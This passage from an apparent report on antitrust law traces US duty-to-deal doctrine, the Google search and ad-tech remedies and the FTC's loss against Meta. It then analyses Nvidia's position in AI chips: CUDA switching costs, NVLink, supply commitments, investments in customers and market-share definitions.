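The FTC did not take the case to the Supreme Court. South Korea's competition authority fined Qualcomm about one trillion won in 2016 over similar policies, and the country's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023. Apple, one of Qualcomm's largest customers, bought most of Intel's phone-modem business and in 2025 put its own modem in an iPhone.

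### From MCI to linkLine

The essential-facilities test comes from MCI's private suit against AT&T over local telephone connections. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Chicago required a plaintiff to show that:

- a monopolist controls the essential facility;
- a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it;
- the monopolist has denied the competitor its use;
- the monopolist could feasibly provide it.

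MCI met this test because it could not duplicate AT&T's local networks and AT&T had no good technical reason for refusing to connect MCI. In *Intergraph*, the appeals court added that the doctrine protects only companies that compete with the facility's owner, either in the same market or in one that depends on the facility.

The Supreme Court took a narrower approach in *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and for years it and the owner of the fourth, Highlands, sold a joint ticket to all four. The company then demanded a larger share of the revenue, ended the arrangement, and refused to sell Highlands its ordinary lift tickets even at full price. Highlands' share of the business fell from about 20% to 11%. The Court upheld a verdict for Highlands because the larger company had given up sales and annoyed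 its own customers for no apparent reason except to weaken a rival.

*Trinko* (2004), which arose from the network-sharing rules of the 1996 Telecommunications Act, placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of monopolization law. Verizon had never leased parts of its network voluntarily, so its poor service to competitors did not suggest that it was sacrificing profits to exclude them. The Court worried that forced sharing would discourage both monopolists and rivals from building their own facilities, and that competitors who had to negotiate with each other might collude. Regulators could already order access, so an essential-facilities claim would have added little.

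In *Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. linkLine Communications, Inc.* (2009), independent internet providers challenged AT&T's prices. AT&T sold them high-speed lines wholesale and also sold internet service to households. If AT&T charged providers $30 a month for a line and households $32 for the finished service, a provider with $5 in other costs would lose $3 on each customer by matching AT&T's retail price. The Supreme Court held that this "price squeeze" was lawful unless the retail price was itself below cost and met the other conditions for predatory pricing. Since AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell the lines, it had no duty to price them so that rivals could make a profit. The Court also did not want judges to supervise both prices and the gap between them.

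### What is left of a duty to share

A plaintiff can still win under *Aspen* if a monopolist ends a voluntary, profitable arrangement with a competitor and gives up short-term profit to exclude that competitor. *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013) shows how hard this is to prove. In 1994 Microsoft gave other software companies early access to certain Windows interfaces and then withdrew it, which Novell blamed for delays to its WordPerfect word processor. The federal appeals court in Denver ruled for Microsoft, partly because withdrawing access had probably helped Microsoft's own office programs and immediately raised its total profits.

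The law is stricter when a monopolist attaches conditions to its sales. In 1951 the Supreme Court ruled against an Ohio newspaper that refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. The plaintiff in such a case is challenging the condition, so it does not have to establish a general duty to deal. Nvidia reportedly ties chip supply to other purchases, which would raise this kind of claim. A court can also order a company to share technology as a remedy for another violation, as with Microsoft's protocols.

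Critics object that the *Aspen* rule favours a monopolist that has never cooperated with anyone over one that cooperated and then stopped. The profit-sacrifice requirement also misses exclusion that is immediately profitable, as in *Novell*. A court does not always have to devise a price, because if the monopolist already sells the same input to other customers, the court can order it to offer a rival the same terms. This approach addresses the Supreme Court's worry about central planning quite well for a finished chip with many buyers. It works less well for an interface or internal software that the company has never sold, as the years of work on Microsoft's protocol documents showed.

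In 2020 the staff of a House antitrust subcommittee recommended that Congress override *Trinko* and *linkLine*, but bills to impose new access duties on large technology platforms failed in the next Congress. European law, by contrast, has broadened duties to deal. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car displays. It held that such a refusal can be illegal even if the app could survive without access, provided the dominant company built the platform for outside developers as well as itself. The company may still refuse if access is technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security. Otherwise it may have to build the connection within a reasonable time, and can charge an appropriate fee for the work.

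## Remedies against Google and the Meta ruling, 2020–2026

Although the Supreme Court had narrowed companies' duty to deal with rivals, plaintiffs could still challenge exclusive contracts, tying and acquisitions. The government challenged Google's exclusive contracts and tying, and acquisitions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. One judge found that Google had illegally monopolized markets in web search, and another found that it had done so in advertising technology. Both refused to break up the company. A third judge ruled for Meta because the FTC had not proved that the company still had a monopoly.

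### The default deals in search

Many people use whichever search engine is the default on their phone or browser, and Google paid to be that default. In 2021 it paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers more than $26 billion. Apple received an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that these agreements violated section 2. About half of all US searches went through the defaults they covered. Another 20% came from people who had downloaded Google's Chrome browser, which left about 30% for rivals to compete over. Android phone makers and carriers that took a share of Google's advertising revenue generally could not install or promote a rival search engine, and the contracts lasted for years.

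Search engines improve by recording what people look for and which results they click. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Microsoft would have needed 17.5 years to collect the click data that Google gathered in 13 months. Better results attracted more users and advertising revenue, and Google could spend that revenue on the next round of default payments. Mehta also found that the payments discouraged Apple from building its own search engine.

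Google objected that it already had 80% of searches and the best search engine before the period in question. It also said the government had not identified any phone maker or carrier that wanted a different default. Mehta agreed that Google's search engine was the best and that Microsoft had been late to adapt to mobile phones. But he thought the contracts had made it impossible for Microsoft to recover.

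### Why Google kept Chrome

The Justice Department proposed its remedies in November 2024, including the sale of Chrome, according to Reason's *Trump and Biden Tried To Break Up Google. Now They've Both Failed* (2025). Google offered to give up exclusive terms for three years. Mehta's decision of September 2, 2025, fell between the two:

| Government's request | Mehta's decision |
|---|---|
| Sell Chrome | Refused |
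| Sell the Android operating system if competition has not recovered in five years | Refused |
| Stop nearly all payments for distributing search | Refused for now, but Google cannot demand exclusivity |
| Share search data with competitors repeatedly | Granted in part, with a single copy of the index data |
| Supply search results to competitors for ten years at marginal cost | Five years at commercial prices |
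| Offer users a menu of search engines | Refused |
| Keep the order in force for up to ten years | Six years |

Mehta had to be more confident that illegal conduct had preserved Google's monopoly before he could impose a more drastic order. The evidence was better than in the Microsoft case because Google had excluded established search engines, while Microsoft had excluded young products, and Mehta called the inference strong. But Google's engineering, brand and search quality had also preserved its position, and after two trials he could not attribute enough of its dominance to the contracts to justify ordering a sale.

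This reasoning sets a very high bar for plaintiffs. Mehta himself wrote that a monopolist cannot avoid stiffer remedies just by pointing to lawful reasons for its success, and nearly every dominant technology company has such reasons. If a strong inference is not enough, it is hard to see what evidence a plaintiff could offer. Nvidia, whose chips also became popular on their merits, could make the same argument against a breakup.

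His practical objections to selling Chrome were more convincing. Google had not used the browser to impose the illegal contracts, and more than 80% of its users lived outside the United States. Chrome also depended on Google's servers, security services and private software interfaces. The government's own economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that a sale would move only 7% of the market from Google to its rivals. For Android, the government offered no evidence that a sale was feasible, and Chipty agreed that the proposal "seemed to go too far".

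Google had also built Chrome itself. Sam Weinstein, a former Justice Department antitrust lawyer, told the ABA Journal that the decision fitted judges' traditional reluctance to break up companies, especially those that had grown organically.

### Default payments and the arrival of chatbots

Mehta found the case for banning payments sound in principle. Without Google's money, phone makers would have a reason to sell the default position to another search engine, and Apple might enter the search market. Chipty predicted that up to 31% of searches could move to competitors, though Mehta thought her figure too speculative.

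The judge worried about the immediate effects of banning Google's payments for default placement. Phone makers would probably keep Google as the default anyway, because their customers preferred it, and Google would save tens of billions of dollars. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, feared that losing the payments could put it out of business. Samsung said it might have to raise prices or remove features. A study of desktop browsers suggested that making Microsoft's Bing the default would substantially reduce Google's share, but would leave many people with a search engine they liked less because they would not bother to switch back.

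AI chatbots made Mehta more willing to let the payments continue. No witness at the first trial had described them as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. Investors had once avoided search, but AI companies were now raising enough money to bid against Google for default positions. Mehta hoped those with better products would do so, and said he might reconsider banning the payments if competition did not return.

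This was a prediction, and other findings in the District Court's opinion were evidence against it. Microsoft had added AI to Bing without winning any new defaults or, as far as Mehta knew, any market share, and chatbots had not replaced search engines. He relied on these facts to reject Google's argument that AI had already made search competitive. AI could still change the market later, but if it does not, the wait will hurt Google's rivals most.

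### What Google has to share

Mehta thought a ban on exclusive contracts would not be enough, because Google would keep the data and revenue it had gained from them. He cited a July 2025 appeals ruling on Google's Play Store, which upheld an order giving rival app stores access to Google's catalogue of apps. The appeals court reasoned that when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, a remedy may address the advantage that illegal conduct added.

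New search engines face what the industry calls the "80–20 problem". They can fairly quickly build an index that answers about 80% of queries. The rest are mostly rare queries whose answers may be on obscure pages a newcomer does not know exist. Finding those pages is expensive because the web is full of duplicates and spam. Google removes duplicates to reduce about a trillion links to the 100 billion pages it processes for possible inclusion in its index.

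Google therefore has to give approved competitors a list of the pages in its index, with their addresses. The list also shows which pages are duplicates, when Google first saw and last visited each page, how likely it is to be spam, and which type of device it suits. Competitors pay only what it costs Google to supply the list, but they must still visit the pages and build their own index. Google can keep its measures of a page's quality and popularity secret, but it must share some data about how people use its search engine.

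Each competitor gets the index data only once, which limits how much it can benefit from Google's future work but also means the data will become outdated as websites change. The order most helps a company that already has the money and engineers to build an index and mainly needs to know where to find pages.

Competitors can also buy search results from Google, an arrangement called syndication, while they build their own systems. They can use it for up to 40% of their queries in the first year, after which the limit falls. Mehta chose 40% because a study had found that nearly 39% of desktop searches on Bing were for rare queries.

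The government wanted Google to charge only its marginal cost, the extra cost of supplying these results. Brave, a small company with its own search index, warned that other firms would then rebrand Google's results and have little reason to build anything. Brave also sold search results and could not match that price. Mehta agreed with Brave and required Google to offer the same financial terms it gave other customers. The FCC had struggled with a similar problem when it set prices for leasing parts of the telephone network.

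AI companies such as OpenAI can qualify for the data and search results if they plan to compete in search or with search engines. Google objected that chatbots were outside the markets it had monopolized. To include them, Mehta relied on the Microsoft decree, which had covered server software because that software had become the next threat to Windows. He also applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's AI assistant, Gemini. Including AI companies made the order more useful in 2025 than if it had covered only traditional search engines.

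A technical committee helps the government and the court supervise the order. In October 2026 Google complained that the enforcers were demanding more than Mehta had ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The parties were still arguing about the details more than a year after the ruling, as happened with Microsoft's protocols.

Both sides also appealed. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the D.C. Circuit to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn the decision to allow payments (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). The states argued that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wanted the monopoly finding overturned, arguing that it had competed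 on the merits. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The case was still open in early December, more than six years after the complaint.

### Advertising technology

Websites that sell advertising space use a program called an ad server to decide which advertisement to show. An ad exchange runs auctions in which advertisers bid for that space. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX, so it can set up DFP to favour AdX.

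In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court in eastern Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolized two markets for display advertising on the open web and had tied its products in those markets together, as Digiday's *Everything you need to know about the closing stages* recounts. Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC* contrasts this case with the search case, which was about distribution contracts. Brinkema examined how Google had connected its products and designed them to exclude competitors, so her case is the closer parallel to a dispute over chips and the software that runs on them.

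The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that decides the final auction in DFP, and possibly sell the rest of DFP later. Brinkema rejected all three proposals on September 2, 2026, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). She adopted most of the conduct rules that each side suggested (PPC Land, *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*, 2026). The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief" and emphasised that Google would have to integrate its products closely with its rivals' products.

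The case for a sale was stronger here than for Chrome, because Google's violation depended on controlling both the ad server and the exchange. As long as it owns both, it has a reason to favour its own exchange in ways the rules do not cover. Judge Greene had preferred to break up the Bell System for much the same reason. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports the European Commission's view that only selling part of Google's advertising services would solve the problem. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) criticises both American judges for leaving Google with its "dangerous competitive weapons". Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

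Conduct rules, however, can start sooner than a sale. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire* (2025) estimated that appeals could take 18 to 30 months and delay any sale until well into 2028. Publishers might benefit more from an imperfect rule that starts early than from a sale that comes after the market has changed. How much the rule helps them will depend on whether outsiders can detect favouritism inside an automated auction.

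Brinkema gave the parties 30 days to propose a final judgment. The Justice Department did not rule out appealing her refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google has wanted to challenge the 2025 liability ruling. News organisations had not reported a final judgment or an appeal by early December 2026.

### The Meta ruling

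The FTC sued Facebook, as Meta was then called, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It accused the company of buying young competitors to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. The FTC counted only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe in this market.

Meta's market share depended on whether the market included TikTok and YouTube. If people spend 80 hours on Meta's apps for every 20 on Snapchat and MeWe, Meta has 80% of the market as the FTC defined it. If they also spend 80 hours on TikTok and YouTube, including those apps lowers Meta's share to 44%, which is too little for a court to presume monopoly power.

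Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025. The evidence in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) showed that Facebook and Instagram had shifted away from posts by friends, which accounted for only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, many of them AI-selected short clips from strangers. TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by 2025, offered nearly the same thing.

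Boasberg also examined what people did when they could not use an app, such as during a 2021 Meta outage and after India banned TikTok. He concluded that users treated TikTok and YouTube as alternatives to Meta's apps. He added, in a passage quoted in Steptoe's *Musings on Meta*, that including TikTok alone in the market would defeat the FTC's case.

The FTC had sued under section 13(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it seek an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that Boasberg took this to mean the FTC had to prove a current or imminent violation. He therefore did not decide whether Meta had been a monopolist in 2012 or 2014, or whether the purchases had been illegal then. The FTC might have done better if it had only needed to prove a monopoly at the time of the purchases.

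This rule can reward delay, because a company can buy a competitor, profit from the purchase for years, and keep it if new technology creates other rivals before trial. The FTC waited eight years after the Instagram purchase to sue, and the case took almost five more. But an injunction is meant to improve the current market. If TikTok already gives users a real choice, separating Instagram from Facebook may do little for them.

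Market changes hurt the government in both the Meta and Google search cases, but at different stages. TikTok became a major competitor before Boasberg decided whether Meta had a monopoly, so the FTC lost entirely. Chatbots became a serious threat to Google only after the first search trial, so they weakened the remedy but left the finding of liability in place. The Justice Department sues under the Sherman Act, so Boasberg's reading of section 13(b) does not automatically bind it. But a changing market can still defeat its cases, as happened with the IBM suit, which the department abandoned in 1982.

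Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the agencies' record at 0–3 in recent attempts to break up large technology companies. That count includes Meta, although Boasberg never had to consider a remedy. The two Google decisions are better evidence of how reluctant judges are to order a breakup after finding an illegal monopoly.

The FTC appealed to the D.C. Circuit and in October 2026 was still pressing it to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has filed a brief supporting Meta and disputing the FTC's reading of its power to sue (Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*). If the appeals court accepts the FTC's reading, the agency could challenge old acquisitions without proving that the buyer is still a monopolist at the time of trial.

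## How the AI-chip market works

Meta won its case because the judge counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors. A monopolization case against Nvidia could similarly depend on which chips the court counts as competitors. In late 2025 Nvidia shipped about 93% of the computing power in the AI graphics processors (GPUs) that it and AMD sold, but about two-thirds if Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's chips are included. The court would also have to examine how Nvidia keeps its customers, because some of its advantages come from better products and others might come from excluding rivals.

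### From lithography machines to the cloud

Engineers use specialised software to design an accelerator, then send the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The foundry or a contractor then packages the chip by mounting the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data. Manufacturers build the accelerators into servers, and cloud companies rent out time on them.

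One to three firms dominate nearly every stage. The OECD collected most of the estimates below, and the cloud figure comes from its *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026).

| Stage | Leading firms | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Chip-design software | Cadence, Synopsys, Arm | over 60% together |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC | 90% (2024) |
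| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, ahead of Samsung and Micron | over 50% for SK Hynix (2025) |
| GPUs for AI | Nvidia | over 80% (2025) |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 74% together (2023) |

Nvidia and most of its competitors depend on the same foundry, TSMC. Its management said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used TSMC's technology.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, and kept 74.8% of it after production costs. In 2025 TSMC kept about 60% of its revenue and ASML 53%. Both face fewer serious rivals than Nvidia, so a company's margin is a poor guide to how hard the company would be to replace. Memory makers have recently been taking more of the profit. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% around the end of 2026, mainly because memory has become so expensive.

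### Why Nvidia owns no factories

An advanced chip factory takes years to build and pays for itself only at very large scale. TSMC can spread the cost over many customers. A chip designer with its own factory would also be stuck if the factory's technology fell behind, as Intel's did.

Nvidia has expanded into the products around its GPUs. It designs general-purpose processors, network equipment, complete server racks and the software that runs them. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Colette Kress, explained how this raises sales per data centre. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, brought Nvidia roughly $18 billion in sales with its 2022 generation of chips and brings in about $40 billion with the newest, Vera Rubin.

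Nvidia is integrated differently from AT&T. It owns neither the factories that make its chips nor a large cloud business, so it cannot shut out competitors simply by refusing to buy from them. To shut out a rival, it would have to use its terms of sale, its interfaces, its orders to suppliers or its investments in customers.

### Performance

Nvidia releases a new chip design almost every year. It says its Vera Rubin design processes 30 times as much per megawatt as the previous generation. This is the seller's own figure, probably for a favourable task, but customers are ordering more chips than Nvidia can deliver.

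The same Nvidia system can also prepare data, train a model and then run it (inference). Buyers will pay extra for this flexibility because AI methods change during the life of a data centre. This is an advantage on merit, and charging a high price for it is legal under *Trinko*. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) puts the price of a top Nvidia accelerator at about $30,000 and its margin at about 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's.

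### CUDA and the cost of switching

Nvidia introduced its CUDA software in 2006, long before most of the AI industry existed. AI researchers usually write in a framework such as PyTorch, which handles common operations. On an Nvidia machine, the framework calls CUDA's libraries of finely tuned routines for jobs such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers who need something unusual write their own small GPU programs, called kernels.

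To move this code to another company's chip, engineers have to:

1. replace each call to an Nvidia library with the rival's equivalent, or write one if none exists;
2. translate the custom kernels, which AMD's conversion tools can partly automate;
3. retune the result, because chips differ in how they store data and group calculations, and correct code can still run slowly;
4. check that the model gives the same answers and that training runs lasting weeks do not fail.

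A program written entirely in PyTorch may need few changes to run on AMD or Google chips, since both companies support the framework, but a heavily customised system can need months of work.

Suppose moving a company's code off CUDA costs $25 million, Nvidia's chip sells for $30,000 and an equally good rival chip sells for $24,000. A company that needs 10,000 chips saves $60 million on chips by switching, which more than covers the cost of the move. A company that needs 500 saves only $3 million. To win it over, the rival would have to undercut Nvidia by $50,000 a chip, which is more than Nvidia's chip costs. A smaller company probably has less code to move, but CUDA still makes switching harder to justify for small buyers than for large ones.

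The applications barrier protected Windows in a similar way, but Windows users could not rewrite other companies' programs. The largest AI companies write much of their own software and can move it to other chips if the savings are big enough. AI coding agents can now do much of this work, so the barrier is probably falling for everyone else too.

Su Lian Jye of the research firm Omdia says in Koh (2026), *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, that CUDA saves developers from having to code complex functions from scratch. The OECD, however, lists high switching costs and existing software ecosystems among the features of AI hardware that threaten competition. Nvidia earned its lead by investing in software early, and that software is now a barrier to entry.

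One of Nvidia's licence terms looks more like exclusion. It forbids users to decompile the output of CUDA's tools to run it on other companies' chips, which does nothing to make CUDA better. The term blocks a shortcut for moving software to those chips, but developers can still use the main method, which is to adapt their own source code.

### NVLink and networking

Large models do not fit into one chip's memory, so engineers split them across many chips that constantly exchange results. Chips do no useful work while they wait for data, so a system with faster chips can still be slower overall. If Nvidia's chips take 6 milliseconds to calculate a step and 4 to exchange the results, the whole step takes 10. A rival's chips might calculate in 4 milliseconds but need 8 for the exchange over a slower link, for a total of 12.

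Nvidia's link, NVLink, joins 72 GPUs in a single rack. Other Nvidia equipment connects the racks, including InfiniBand, which Nvidia gained when it bought Mellanox. Nvidia reported that its data-centre networking sales tripled from a year earlier to $14.8 billion in the quarter to April 2026, while its data-centre computing sales rose 77% to $60.4 billion.

NVLink's speed gives Nvidia an advantage on merit, but NVLink is also a barrier to entry. Customers cannot put AMD's GPUs into an Nvidia rack, so a new chip maker needs a good network as well as a good chip. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, told investors that customers "can still mix and match". Nvidia began offering NVLink to some makers of custom chips in 2025, and AMD, Intel and others have published a competing open standard, UALink.

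Nvidia would be excluding competitors if it supplied scarce GPUs only to customers that also bought its network equipment, or if it made its GPUs work badly with other companies' equipment. The FTC's 2010 order against Intel addressed the second practice.

### Buying up capacity in advance

Chip makers reserve factory time and memory long before they need them. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* put the company's commitments to suppliers at $95.2 billion in January 2026. By autumn they had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Commitments to customers bring the total to $540 billion (Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

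Each memory stack that Nvidia reserves leaves one fewer for AMD and start-ups, at least until suppliers expand. The orders could raise rivals' costs even if Nvidia only wants to secure its own supply. But they also give suppliers a reason to build new factories, and Kress has said that Nvidia is willing to help suppliers with capital so they can expand faster.

A plaintiff would have a much better case if Nvidia were reserving capacity it did not need, but its forecasts suggest that it does need the capacity. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that in November Nvidia predicted sales growth of 75% in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. That implies sales of around $740 billion and, at the margin Nvidia expects, production costs of about $200 billion. The commitments therefore cover roughly two years of production. That is a lot, but Nvidia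 says its customers wanted more chips than it had forecast, and it expects the shortage to last until at least early 2028.

### Who gets chips in a shortage

When a product is scarce, the seller can reward or punish customers without changing its price. Suppose a cloud company plans to buy a tenth of its accelerators from AMD but believes Nvidia will respond by delivering the other nine-tenths three months late. The delay could cost the company more than it would save on AMD's chips. Nvidia would not have to write anything into a contract, and a late delivery could have many innocent causes.

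In 2024 Jonathan Ross, then head of the chip start-up Groq, said customers feared that Nvidia would slow their deliveries if they bought from its competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that year that the company tried to allocate its chips fairly. Groq was competing with Nvidia at the time, though it has since become a partner, and customers' fears do not prove that Nvidia retaliated.

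Nvidia's control over which customers get scarce chips is the advantage most likely to involve unlawful exclusion, but that exclusion would also be among the hardest to prove. A court would need delivery records showing that Nvidia treated similar customers differently after some of them bought from other suppliers. A shortage also gives Nvidia a lawful reason to favour some customers, such as those whose buildings and power supply are ready.

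### Investments in customers

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 2026, almost twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov (2026), *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). By August it had put nearly $50 billion into the leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It also promised $32 billion to "neoclouds", smaller companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent them out, and guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' obligations.

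Under one arrangement, Nvidia promises to pay for part of a neocloud's capacity if nobody else rents it, and in return gets a share of the rental income above a set level. The promise makes banks more willing to lend to the neocloud. "We get paid twice," Kress told investors, once for the hardware and again from the rent.

Critics call this circular financing because Nvidia may be funding demand for its own chips. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, warned that if AI spending fell, Nvidia would lose both chip sales and the value of its shares. Nvidia replies that AI developers are growing faster than their credit can support, and that it could redeploy the chips if a customer failed. It expects the developers it supports financially to provide about a quarter of its business next year.

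These investments can also give Nvidia an edge over competitors, which raises an antitrust concern that financial risk alone does not. Suppose a developer offers $10 billion of its shares to whichever company supplies it with $10 billion of chips. At a 75% margin, Nvidia spends $2.5 billion to make them. A competitor with a 55% margin spends $4.5 billion for the same shares. This comparison overstates Nvidia's advantage during a shortage, because Nvidia could have sold those chips to someone else for cash. The advantage will matter more once supply catches up with demand.

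An investment would become exclusionary if Nvidia required the recipient to avoid other suppliers. One project has such a term. Nvidia guaranteed $105 billion for a data-centre site in Ohio that will host only Nvidia equipment, possibly for 20 years, and OpenAI will use the first part. A restriction on one site forecloses little of the market, and OpenAI can still buy other chips for use elsewhere. It has also designed its own chip, called Jalapeño, with Broadcom. When an analyst asked why Nvidia was funding companies developing competing chips, Huang said he only regretted not investing "more and sooner".

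### The competitors

Nvidia's most serious competitors are its customers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Companies of that size can afford to design chips for their own work. Google held the largest share, mostly in its tensor processing units (TPUs). Amazon has its Trainium chips, Microsoft and Meta have their own designs, and Broadcom helps several of these companies turn designs into products.

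Until 2026, outsiders could only rent TPUs through Google's cloud. Epoch AI (2026) noted in April that Broadcom planned to sell TPUs to customers such as Anthropic, and Huxiu reported in August that Google was opening up outside sales. Anthropic has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for chips from companies other than Nvidia. It also runs its models on Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, which shows that a company with enough engineers can overcome the CUDA barrier.

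AMD sells the closest substitute for Nvidia's GPUs. In October 2025 AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with enough GPUs to use six gigawatts of power. Its data-centre sales more than doubled in a year to $6.7 billion a quarter, according to Huxiu. That figure includes ordinary server processors, and Nvidia's data-centre sales were still over thirteen times as large. About 150 companies worldwide are also developing AI chips, many of them for inference.

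Software that works on several kinds of chip helps all these competitors. Besides PyTorch, developers can use OpenAI's Triton, a language for writing kernels that run on both Nvidia's and AMD's chips, or tools from the start-up Modular. But researchers have been slow to switch. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found that mentions of AMD's chips in research papers nearly doubled to 472, but mentions of Nvidia's chips still far outnumbered all the others. These counts mostly measure researchers' habits, because academic papers contain little information about what large companies run in their data centres.

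In China, Nvidia's share of accelerator shipments fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei had 28% (Radar Digital, *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026)). The main cause was US export controls, which ban Nvidia's best chips from China. Huawei sells few accelerators elsewhere, so it does not yet limit what Nvidia can charge American customers. It could do so later if it uses revenue from its protected home market to develop better chips and software.

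### How the market definition changes Nvidia's share

A widely quoted 2025 estimate put Nvidia's share of the data-centre GPU market at 92%. More recent figures range from about 80% (Koh, November 2026) to about 90% (Huxiu, August 2026). The estimates differ partly because some count only GPUs and others include other accelerators.

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* converts each company's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 into the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, so different market definitions can be compared using the same data. Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000.

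| Market | Companies included | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs on general sale ("merchant" GPUs) | Nvidia, AMD | 93% |
| All accelerators | all five | 66% |
| Accelerators used for inference | all five | 56%, on the assumption below |

No published figures separate inference from training for all five companies. The last row assumes that customers use half of Nvidia's computing power for inference and three-quarters of everyone else's. If the proportions were equal, Nvidia's share would stay at 66%. The true figure could be higher than that, since Chen (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that Nvidia was gaining ground in inference. A court might also refuse to treat inference as a separate market, because owners can switch an Nvidia chip between training and inference.

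These shares are approximate. They are based on theoretical calculating speed, which ignores memory and networking, and they leave out smaller makers. Epoch AI, which tracks the same companies, warns that most of them do not disclose their chip sales.

Still, the difference between 93% and 66% could decide a case. In the Alcoa case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 33% was not, and 60% to 64% was doubtful. Nvidia would argue for including TPUs in the market, because Google would have to buy many more GPUs without them. A plaintiff would answer that most of the TPUs shipped in 2025 were never for sale, though that answer weakens as Google sells more of them to outsiders. The plaintiff could also point to the error in the cellophane case, since some customers may be turning to TPUs only because Nvidia already charges a monopoly price.

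A plaintiff might do better with a market limited to customers that cannot make their own chips. In *Grinnell*, the Supreme Court focused on customers who would accept only a central alarm station. Nvidia has described a similar group, telling investors that it has a massive market beyond the large cloud companies, made up of customers "with no interest in designing their own custom silicon". The part of its business that includes these customers brought in $47.5 billion in the latest quarter, or 44% of its data-centre sales. Nvidia could reply that these customers can rent Google's or Amazon's chips by the hour, so a court would have to decide whether renting computing power is a real substitute for buying GPUs.

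## Merger reviews and investigations of Nvidia, 2019–2026

No authority has taken Nvidia to trial over how it sells AI chips, so no court has yet had to define the market for them. Authorities have affected the company mainly by reviewing its acquisitions. In 2022, their opposition ended its attempt to buy Arm, and China attached conditions to its purchase of Mellanox. By autumn 2026, a French investigation of Nvidia's conduct had lasted three years and an American one more than two years, but neither had produced a ruling.

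### Mellanox and China's conditions

In March 2019 Nvidia agreed to pay $6.9 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli company that made networking equipment for data centres. They did not compete, but customers used their products together. After the merger, Nvidia might therefore require GPU buyers to buy Mellanox's equipment too, or make its GPUs work badly with other companies' networking equipment.

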